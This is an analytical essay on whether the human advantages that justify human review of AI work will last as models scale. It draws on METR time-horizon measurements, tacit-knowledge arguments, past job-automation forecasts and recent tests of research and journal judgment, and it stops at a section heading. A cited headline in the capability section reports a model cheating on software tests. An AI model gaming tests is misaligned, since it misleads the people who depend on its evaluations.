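# Will the gaps that justify human judgment in AI-assisted work last as models scale?

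## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Many organisations that use AI systems keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must contribute to the system's work or approve it before it takes effect. One common justification is that people still do some things better than the models, such as judging what an institution will accept, foreseeing how a change will affect the people and machines around it, and sensing that something is wrong before anyone has raised the alarm. A capability gap is the difference between how well people and AI systems do a given task. Models keep improving, so it matters whether these gaps will last and how the need for a person would change if they closed. The question is easy to ask badly because an organisation can need a person for reasons that have little to do with how good the model is.

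### A caseworker and her letters

Suppose a benefits agency uses an agent to rewrite its eligibility letters. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal. This one opens each claimant's file, drafts a letter in plainer language and puts it in a queue. It also shortens the deadline for sending in documents from 28 days to 14. A caseworker reads the queued letters before they go out.

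The caseworker strikes out a sentence warning claimants that payments "will stop" if they do not reply. The sentence is clear and, as far as it goes, true. But last year the ombudsman, an official who handles complaints against public bodies, ruled that the agency may not use that wording before an officer has looked at the case. Her correction is an act of institutional judgment, which means knowing what an organisation, profession or field will count as important, acceptable or legitimate in a particular case. An opinion essay in Social Europe gives examples from higher up in government, such as knowing which precedent governs an unusual case or which line in a budget hides a real problem. The essay treats this as tacit knowledge (knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words), which lives in people and not in documents. That claim is too strong for the caseworker's correction,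 because the ruling is written down, though her skill in seeing that it covers a new sentence may be tacit.

Next she objects that the two-week deadline is too short for anyone who needs a document from a landlord or a hospital. Those claimants will miss the date, the payment software will suspend them, they will appeal, and the appeals office will fall so far behind that people with unrelated cases wait for months. She is doing consequence modelling, which means predicting what an action will do in a system of people, rules and machines that react to it. A reader who checked only the letter would find nothing wrong with it, because the damage comes from how people and software respond.

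Tacit detection is noticing that something is wrong before anyone has said to look, and often before being able to say why. For example, she holds back a batch of forty letters because she doesn't like the look of them, even though the grammar is fine and each letter cites the right rule. Only an hour later does she work out that all forty show the same housing cost to the penny, which never happens with real rents.

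In practice the three overlap. They need separate names partly because researchers have to test them differently. Researchers can ask a model directly whether a wording is acceptable. To test a prediction about the appeals office, they have to wait for the appeals or use a past case with a known outcome. They can't test whether a model would have noticed the odd batch by asking it whether the batch looks odd, because asking reveals what the model was supposed to notice.

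### Ability, information and authority

The agency might need the caseworker because the model lacks the ability to get the letter right, even with every relevant fact in front of it. Or the model might lack information that only she has, such as the two vacancies the appeals office mentioned on the phone last week. Or it might lack the authority to decide. If the agency's rules give the decision to an officer, even a perfect draft isn't final until she signs it. Legal duties of human oversight can have the same effect.

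We can tell these gaps apart by changing one thing at a time. If the agent's errors disappear once it has the ruling, the case notes and the staffing figures, she was supplying information. If the errors persist, but a newer model with the same files doesn't make them, the agent lacked ability. If the letters still aren't allowed to go out without her when every draft is faultless, she is supplying authority.

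Scaling means improving models by adding training compute, data and reinforcement learning, and by letting them compute longer on each task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, attributed major advances that year to reinforcement learning for reasoning, largely without bigger training runs, and found the most striking results where answers are easy to verify. As of November 2026, reinforcement learning had driven the gains in coding and mathematics but was still harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The caseworker's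 problems look like this, because ombudsman rulings are rare and appeals arrive months after the letter.

Scaling directly affects only one of the three reasons for needing her, which is ability. Making a model larger does not give it the contents of last week's phone call or the power to suspend a payment. Scaling can help indirectly, since a more capable agent can search the files better or ask her a more precise question, and the agency may change its rules about who signs after a long record of good drafts. But someone has to grant the access or change the rule, and they may decline.

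Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that organisations often mistake an AI system's missing information for missing ability. An organisation typically gives the system its written procedure, while staff also use exceptions, judgments and past repairs that the procedure omits. In their example, a customer-service rule requires showing empathy before discussing a solution. A customer keeps asking for the amount of a refund, receives more sympathy and gets angrier. The organisation may blame the system's lack of common sense, although nobody had given it the exception. Even a full list of exceptions would not settle whether this customer currently wants to be heard or to know the refund amount. Sometimes the system can fetch such a fact from a database; at other times a person has to interpret the situation on the spot.

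Li and Zhao therefore object to the phrase "human in the loop", which leaves the human's role unspecified. An instruction to send complex cases to a person leaves "complex" undefined. They would replace it with "Escalate when the customer's need type cannot be reliably determined", which specifies what the person must determine. The benefits agency could likewise send the caseworker any letter that warns of a lost payment when the file leaves unclear whether an officer has reviewed the case. She would then know what to look for, and the agency could check later whether it still needed her for that.

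The argument is conceptual and rests on worked examples, so it does not show how many workplace failures have this cause. A stronger model might also guess the unwritten exception, in which case the missing information would matter less. But Li and Zhao give one reason some information may still stay with people. Their method depends on candid accounts of failure, and staff may stop giving them once each failure becomes a permanent record with a name attached. A fall in newly reported problems can therefore mean that the rules have matured or that staff have stopped reporting them. Their handoff rule also does not cover authority in the sense used here, since an officer may have to sign even when every fact is settled.

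### What would count as a stable gap

A stable gap is a capability gap that stays about the same size on the same task over successive model generations. If $h$ is the score of a group of people on a task and $m_k$ is the score of the $k$-th generation of models on it, the gap is

$$g_k = h - m_k$$

and it is stable if $g_k$ stays roughly constant as $k$ grows. The arithmetic is trivial. The hard part is to hold everything except the model fixed, including the task, the scoring, the people and the information that both sides receive.

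Changing the tasks can change the result considerably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the 50% time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long people with relevant expertise typically take. METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs the model on the same set, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In January 2026, it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed its testing software and compared slightly different sets of models,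 but it attributes most of the shift in the estimates to the new tasks and random noise. A gap could easily appear to change for the same reasons.

The answer also depends on which people the models are compared with. METR uses skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience but start each task without prior context. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens these professionals to new hires or freelance contractors. A model could match a new hire at the benefits agency and still be well behind a caseworker with fifteen years there.

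The human score can also fall. The Social Europe essay warns that institutions which adopt AI will first cut junior posts, where people practise judgment, but it does not measure any resulting decline in judgment. If judgment is declining, a gap could close without any model getting better. In a test that recruited new caseworkers every year, this would look like an improvement in the models.

If the agency repeated one fixed test with each new model, the caseworker might beat every model by about the same margin, which would be a stable gap, or her margin might shrink until it disappeared. The fixed test would miss a third pattern, in which people hand over each task as the models master it and move to a harder one. This year she corrects wording, next year the agent handles wording and she reviews deadlines, and the year after that she only investigates strange batches. A yearly survey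 would correctly show that she does something the agent cannot do, even though none of the particular gaps would have lasted.

AI testing already works this way. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (from the newsletter Second Thoughts, May 2025) describes how models master a benchmark soon after its introduction, and someone then builds a harder one whose scores nobody can compare with the old ones. A reader who looks only at the newest benchmark will nearly always see people ahead. Telling this pattern from a stable gap requires testing this year's model on last year's task.

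The distinction matters for human-in-the-loop dependency, where the work comes out worse, or cannot lawfully be done, without the person. If the gap were stable, an agency could build a permanent post around a known task. If people keep moving to harder tasks, someone will still be needed for as long as such tasks exist and staff can learn them, but any rule that says what the human checks will go out of date.

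### How far general capability has moved by late 2026

METR's January 2026 figures give a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The growth rate seems more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that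 allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Agents are also improving rapidly at ordinary work, but from a much lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, on company research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of that discrepancy probably depends on whose working time is used to measure task length. An expert in a particular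 field may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's generally skilled programmers take, but as Naam says, a factor of ten is too small to explain the whole discrepancy.

Neither series is enough to answer the question about the caseworker, and METR's tasks are especially ill-suited to it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring tends to reduce the need for value judgments, which make up most of institutional judgment. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, whereas the caseworker has to predict how claimants and the appeals office will react. The instructions are also well specified, so there is little opportunity to notice a problem that nobody has mentioned. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore show any of the three patterns on the caseworker's tasks.

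Faster progress wouldn't settle the question either. METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded in November that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That speed would make a shrinking gap close sooner but wouldn't change a stable one.

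METR has begun to test models on work that calls for more judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff finding none of the evaluations useful, and a rating relative to a bar does not measure how far the models are from a human expert. Still, the improvement over the year is a reason not to assume that a gap will last because the task involves judgment. Matt Putz of METR expects trends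 on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

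## Earlier predictions about what machines could not judge

For decades, people who expected machines to stop short of human judgment relied mainly on an argument from tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A course in the theory of the motorcar will not teach someone to drive, and most people recognise a face without being able to say how. Polanyi was writing about people, and economists later turned his observation into a claim about which jobs computers could take.

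### From tacit knowledge to safe jobs

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, divided work into routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine tasks, whose procedures nobody understands well enough to write as code. They expected computers to take over record-keeping and calculation, to make people more productive at medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuasion and management, and to make little difference to truck driving or cleaning.

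The scheme explained the labour market of its time well. From the 1970s, American workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on nonroutine analysis and communication, and the shift was largest in the industries that computerised fastest. The economists estimate that their model accounts for 60% of the rise in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, gave the obstacle its name. Polanyi's paradox is that people do many things easily whose rules they cannot state, so a programmer has nothing to write down. His examples are breaking an egg over a bowl, naming a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and coming up with a hypothesis. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

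1. A computer can do a task only if a programmer has written down the steps.
2. A programmer can write down the steps only if somebody can state them.
3. Nobody can state the steps of tasks that need judgment, flexibility and common sense.
4. So computers cannot do those tasks, and people will keep them.

People might lose a task even if computers can't do it. One way this could happen, which Autor calls environmental control, is that engineers simplify the surroundings until the task no longer needs judgment. In warehouses that use robots from Kiva Systems, a company Amazon bought in 2012, the robots only carry shelves across a level floor. People handle the goods at a loading point and a packing point, so the warehouse needs far less human dexterity than before, even though no robot has become dexterous. The benefits agency could similarly replace its free-text letters with twelve approved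 templates. The caseworker would then have little new wording to judge, without any model having learned to judge it.

### What learning from examples changed

Machine learning made the first step of the argument false. The programmer still writes instructions, but they are instructions for learning and leave out the steps of the task. Suppose radiologists have marked thousands of scans as showing a tumour or not. Call each scan $x_i$ and each mark $y_i$. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with a very large number of adjustable values $\theta$, and training searches for the values that solve

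$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreeing with the radiologist. Her rule for spotting a tumour appears nowhere in this formula. She only has to supply verdicts, which she can do even when she can't explain them.

*The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) describes how experts now pass on their judgment through ordinary work, as when clinicians label images, lawyers correct drafts and designers pick the better of several outputs. Each choice conveys a little of the judgment that experts struggled to put into words for the builders of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s. Tacit knowledge could plausibly be passed on this way without anyone stating it, but the essay does not measure how much of an expert's skill gets across.

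The economists had allowed for something like this. Autor and colleagues wrote that the need for explicit instructions was a binding constraint "at present", and noted in a footnote that neural networks were under development but had so far mattered little. In 2014, Autor described machine learning as an attempt to get around the paradox, but called the remaining challenges immense. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the economist Michael Piore reads him as saying that machines would never fully replace tacit knowledge, which is a stronger claim than Autor made. The economists' argument was sound for hand-written programs, but it fails when people apply it to computers in general.

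Some of the examples were soon out of date. The 2003 paper gave two examples of everyday tasks that computers could not do by following rules: driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner, 1998) had already described a neural network that read several million cheques a day for banks. Two of Autor's four examples from 2014 are also out of date, since phone apps now identify birds from photographs and language models write persuasive paragraphs.

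The formula shows that this kind of learning still requires recorded cases and recorded verdicts on them. A journal's decisions to accept or reject papers provide both, but a remark over lunch about which papers nobody bothers to read any more leaves no record of either.

### Knowledge that a community holds

The version of the argument that survives machine learning is that some knowledge belongs to a group, whose members acquire it by taking part and keep changing it. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. Text records it late and incompletely, so a model trained on text will always be somewhat behind.

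In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) give the example of physicists who study gravitational waves. Collins had sent several of them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard detector design. One respondent called it professionally done, with clear figures and mostly explained equations, but all of them chose to ignore it. They hadn't heard of the journal or the author, the paper cited a small circle of authors, the style was slightly off, and it looked like one more attack on relativity long after physicists had stopped taking such attacks seriously. Someone might build an index of how narrowly a paper cites, but nobody could say where to set the threshold, because respectable authors cite themselves too. The physicists had learned where to set it by talking to one another for years.

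This is institutional judgment in the same sense as the caseworker's, and Piore also finds it in large public agencies. Officials there have wide discretion, but they learn from colleagues to treat similar cases alike, largely without spelling out how. He compares this knowledge to a language, which a grammar book can describe but which speakers keep changing after the book is printed.

Collins and Thorne argue that such knowledge can eventually be written down, but that by then researchers have produced more that hasn't been. In the early days of one type of gas laser, scientists who built it from the circuit diagram put a heavy capacitor on the bench, where it seemed to belong, and the laser didn't work. Groups in contact with a working laboratory copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, and their lasers had a chance of working. Mounting it this way shortened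 the lead, which lowered the inductance, but this became common written knowledge only later.

Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from statistics. He compares a language model to a forecasting model that predicts the next value of a series from past ones. No such model could have foreseen the fall in Volkswagen's share price in 2015, because the cause, software that cheated emissions tests, was secret and had left no trace in the prices. Similarly, he says, an idea that nobody has expressed leaves no trace in the training text. The Volkswagen example is weaker than it looks, because human investors didn't foresee the fall either. The people who knew worked inside the company, and their advantage was information rather than judgment. The comparison also fits models that only imitate text better than it fits models trained on results through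 reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go in 2017 without seeing any human games. Collins and Thorne accept that machines can do well in games with fixed rules and in sciences so settled that progress means solving set puzzles, but their argument concerns fields where people still disagree about what counts.

### The Monty Hall test

Collins and Thorne tested their view by changing the Monty Hall problem, in which a host hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Box A keeps its one-in-three chance of holding the car, which leaves two in three for box B, so the contestant should switch. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. A survivor might well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car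 with no petrol. Box A has a two-in-three chance of holding a goat, so a contestant who wants one should stay.

In late April 2025, they asked 20 language models the question. All 20 advised switching, and none considered that the survivors might want a goat. They also explained the original puzzle to a group of people and then asked them the new question. They discarded four of the 14 replies, and the remaining ten all raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more.

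Collins and Thorne expect the difference to disappear. They write that once people have published and discussed the new puzzle, models will probably handle it "in a year or two", or sooner if developers add the answer by hand. They believe this happened to an earlier variant. In 2023, the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got it right. Collins and Thorne conclude that the models had not become better at reasoning but had absorbed an answer that people had worked out and written down, so the intelligence remained with the people.

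The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. One of the four discarded replies was a bare "yes", which is the advice all the models gave. Two of the ten people whose replies counted put the odds at 50:50, an error the models avoided. More importantly, the fact the models missed is available well outside the conversations of any closed group. Novels and films about the end of the world are full of people looking for food and fuel. The idea was surely in the models' training data, but they failed to apply it, perhaps because the standard answer to a famous puzzle outweighed the unusual detail. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing and admit that it could describe their own result. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when told that a dead cat had gone into Schrödinger's box, putting the probability that the cat was alive at 50%. Such errors show a lack of ability, which better training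 might fix, whereas the physicists' lunch conversation is information that a model has never received.

One of the paper's own examples also counts against the claim that models improve only by absorbing published answers. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors, Collins made up another variant, with opaque doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. It's hard to believe that anyone had discussed that version online, and Collins and Thorne call the success a puzzle. They also grant that better architecture, larger scale and better training can improve models, and say they are describing one class of apparent improvements. That narrower claim is easier to defend than their closing line that models seem cleverer only because people are getting cleverer.

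Re-running the apocalypse question now would prove little, because a model might pass by reasoning or by having read the paper. A fairer test would give old and new models new, unpublished variants on the same day. If the newer models did better, published discussion of those variants couldn't be the reason.

### Why a closing gap is not a stable one

Suppose Collins and Thorne are right about the mechanism. Then every particular gap closes soon after people write about it, and a gap that closes after each publication is not a stable gap. What would last is the supply of new ones. If a field produces $r$ new pieces of unwritten knowledge a year, and each takes $L$ years to reach the models, then at any moment people are ahead on about

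$$r \times L$$

of them. With ten a year and a delay of eighteen months, that makes fifteen. Next year it will still be about fifteen, but mostly different ones, much as the caseworker stays ahead by moving to harder tasks.

The argument then depends on how long new knowledge takes to reach the model, and organisations can shorten that delay. An agency that records its meetings and gives its agent the transcripts doesn't have to wait for publication. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model inside an expert community to learn from its conversation. They think it would still lack the broad apprenticeship in physics that comes before the specialism, and they worry about models learning from spoken discussion that no expert group controls. Both are serious concerns in frontier science, but they matter less for a caseworker, because the agent could be given the ombudsman's ruling the same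 day.

The supply of original material could also run out. Askitas warns that displacing the people who produce it would degrade what the models learn from. In the formula, $r$ would fall and people would be ahead of the models on fewer things.

Collins and Thorne ask in their title where the intelligence is, and their answer could be right without settling who does the work. An employer deciding whether to keep the caseworker needs to know whether the agent's letters are correct. If they are, the fact that the agent learned from people like her makes little difference to her job.

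### Three predictions and what happened

The best-known predictions mixed up whether a machine will be able to do a task with whether people will lose the jobs that include it, and these questions can have different answers.

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for the turn, because the driver takes in so much at once. Autor and colleagues had classified truck driving as nonroutine in 2003. As far as anyone knows, no one has discovered those rules, but Google announced in 2010 that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads. By 2014 Autor was listing driving among the activities that people had considered off limits to computers only a few years earlier. Waymo, the company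 that grew out of Google's project, began offering driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. It still operates within areas it has mapped in advance, which fits Autor's view of the Google car as partly a case of environmental control. The prediction about capability was therefore wrong within about fifteen years, at least in those areas. Most of the driving jobs remain, however, and American employers had more than two million heavy-truck drivers in 2024.

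Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, erred in the other direction. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Systems that could detect single findings soon appeared. In 2017, Stanford researchers reported that their system CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. By 2025, the American regulator had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, but most of them look for one or a few conditions on one type of scan. A radiologist looks for everything, including what the referring doctor didn't ask about, and also talks to colleagues and patients. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 essay for the magazine Works in Progress that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places that year and that vacancy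 rates were at an all-time high. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was partly right about capability, and his ten years have only just run out, but his advice about training was bad, and anyone who followed it made a shortage of radiologists worse.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made the most systematic attempt, in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments and used it to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. The model's inputs measured three "bottlenecks", or tasks they expected to remain hard for computers: handling objects in messy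 surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, which included negotiation and persuasion. They classed 47% of American employment as at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. The estimate was 79% for heavy-truck drivers, whom Levy and Murnane had thought fairly safe nine years earlier, and about 4% for writers and authors.

Models overcame the creative bottleneck early. Since 2022, anyone has been able to get a passable illustration or short story from one in seconds, though the best human work is still better. Models have also overcome part of the social bottleneck. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive,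 and GPT-4 is now an old model. Text debates do not test whether a model can calm a frightened patient or hold a team together, so the rest of the social bottleneck may remain.

Frey and Osborne were asking what would become technically possible, and said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. Newspapers often reported their 47% as a forecast of job losses, and that forecast looks poor so far, since American payrolls grew by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2025. Frey and Osborne's worst errors about what would become technically possible concern the occupations they called safe.

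Levy and Murnane underestimated the machines, but truck drivers kept their jobs anyway. Hinton overestimated how soon better image analysis would affect radiologists' employment. In both cases, how well machines could do the central task was a poor guide to how many people kept working. Neither case shows what happens once a machine can do the whole job, because machines can't yet do that for most truck drivers and radiologists.

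These three predictions are famous partly because they were wrong, or seem to have been. Nobody keeps a list of people who correctly predicted in, say, 2004 that computers would not run a hospital ward by 2026. People have also expected too much of machines, and Collins and Thorne joke that human-like AI is always the same number of years away. We therefore can't estimate from a few remembered failures how often claims about human judgment fail. But a single counterexample can refute a general claim, and the driverless car refutes the claim that machines can't do what nobody can write rules for. A new prediction that machines won't match some kind of human judgment needs a better reason than that people can't explain how they make it.

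### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The best-known forecast of fast progress comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027 and the best AI researchers later that year. In December 2025 the group revised its model and moved its forecast for the full automation of coding roughly three years later. Its main milestone is now an "automated coder", a system that could replace the entire programming staff of a leading AI company. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which would multiply it by six to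 eight each year. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast.

The slow view comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. It sets a much higher bar, requiring an AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

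The two views are closer than their dates suggest. Models can reach the AI Futures Project's milestone while they are still poor at judging what an institution will accept, because code is easy to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires models to be good at everything, so its milestone would come years later if people stayed ahead in even one profession that relies heavily on judgment. Work like the caseworker's could pass to machines at any time between the two dates, and neither date is a forecast for it.

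## Tests of institutional judgment

Researchers have rarely tested older and newer models on the same judgment calls. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes one such test, which draws on the company's own research.

### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code, its coding agent, on open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that led the work astray for a while. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. The judge sided with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and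 with Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these scores don't show that the models choose better than researchers. An adviser only as good as the researcher would usually win such a comparison, since the adviser's mistakes would mostly come at other moments. On that reading, 51% is a poor score, because about half the time Opus 4.5 could not improve on a move that had turned out to be a detour. Anthropic itself says the comparison isn't like for like.

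It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that this figure holds for Mythos Preview and that every decision is of one kind or the other. If researchers go astray in a share $p$ of their decisions, the model has the better suggestion in

$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1-p)$$

of them, which reaches one half only when $p$ is about 0.68. Researchers at a leading laboratory presumably don't go wrong two times out of three. The sum is rough, partly because the judge may have found some suggestions equally good, but it suggests that the researchers were still choosing better overall.

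The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. The judge is a bigger worry, because it is a Claude model and may favour suggestions that resemble what it would have written. Newer Claude models' suggestions may resemble that more closely. The results on the strong moments show that the judge doesn't always side with Claude, but it could still have a milder bias. Nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare what the researchers did with a guess about what would have happened. Anthropic gives a single figure of 20% for all the models on the strong moments. If newer models score higher there too, they are gaining on researchers even where the researchers choose well.

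The test also assumes that someone has already chosen the problem. Anthropic says that large gaps persist in choosing goals, and that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. But it argues that AI systems may eventually acquire this "research taste", as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. The precedents are real, but they include only skills that models went on to acquire, so they can't show how often models gain the skills they lack. A reader can also tell at once whether a model has understood a joke, whereas it may take years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing. Anthropic concedes that more compute and data might never produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

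### Learning a field's taste from its journals

An academic field's journals are a large record of its taste. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on that record. With experts' help, they sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The task is to name the tier from the pitch alone, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

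They then fine-tuned several existing models, meaning they trained them further on a narrow set of examples. The examples were about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field, each labeled with its tier. The test pitches came from other articles, all published after June 2025. In management, where they could recruit suitable people, they compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members and with 174 junior researchers.

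| Who judged the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading general models, March 2026, on average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote (ties left out) | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote (ties left out) | 41.6% |
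| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The best fine-tuned model was also the smallest open model, with four billion parameters. In the other fields, which had no human comparison, the best scores ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. GPT-5.5, a newer general model that Gong and colleagues tested in May 2026, averaged only 30.9% across the eight fields, and longer reasoning did not improve its score. Fine-tuning one of the small models cost about $10 per field.

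This doesn't mean that a small model judges research better than a journal editor. The journals had decided on whole papers, including methods and results that the editors in the study never saw. Each editor rated eight pitches, and each pitch got only about three ratings. The task was also unusual for the editors, who normally decide whether a paper suits one journal and rarely have to guess which of nineteen took it.

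In a second test, Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches from different tiers and asked which was better. GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after, while GPT-5.2 without fine-tuning was right 78.7% of the time. So general models could rank pitches fairly well, but they didn't place the boundaries between tiers where the field does. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. The editors had a milder form of this problem, agreeing moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly more than chance on the tiers. Collins and Thorne's physicists had learned from years of conversation where to set such a threshold. A fine-tuned model learned something similar from a few thousand examples, and Gong and colleagues present their result as a way to access the collective tacit knowledge that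 Collins describes.

For ordinary new cases, imitating past decisions largely amounts to judgment. A model that predicts the field's verdict on articles it was not trained on has learned something about what the field values. Learning this from past decisions does not disqualify it, because editors learn from them too.

A model that imitates past judgments becomes less accurate when the standard changes. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on newer ones. It scored 46.7%, while the same model trained on recent data scored 58.3%. It also used the label "exceptional" about 50% too often, which they attribute to tougher competition for places in top journals. Part of the drop may come from the smaller training set, which had 3,368 pitches instead of 4,479. Regular retraining would fix this kind of drift. It would help less with types of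 work that the field has never published, because the training data would contain no judgments of them. Gong and colleagues also warn that the existing judgments may favour incremental work. If journals began to screen submissions with such a model, its own judgments would also influence the next round of training data.

Gong and colleagues propose using the models for sorting and leaving the uncertain cases to people. The models are well suited to this because they were right 94.6% of the time, on average across the fields, on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. It is less clear that editors would add much on the rest. They calculate that someone who always knew when to believe the editors and when to believe a pair of fine-tuned models would be right 77.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence for keeping the editors than it appears, because random guesses in place of their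 votes would give roughly 70% under the same rule.

A benefits agency with ten years of corrected letters could train a model the same way. The model would learn which wordings officers strike out, but its training data would not include the ombudsman's ruling from last week.

### Rating official reports and deciding legal questions

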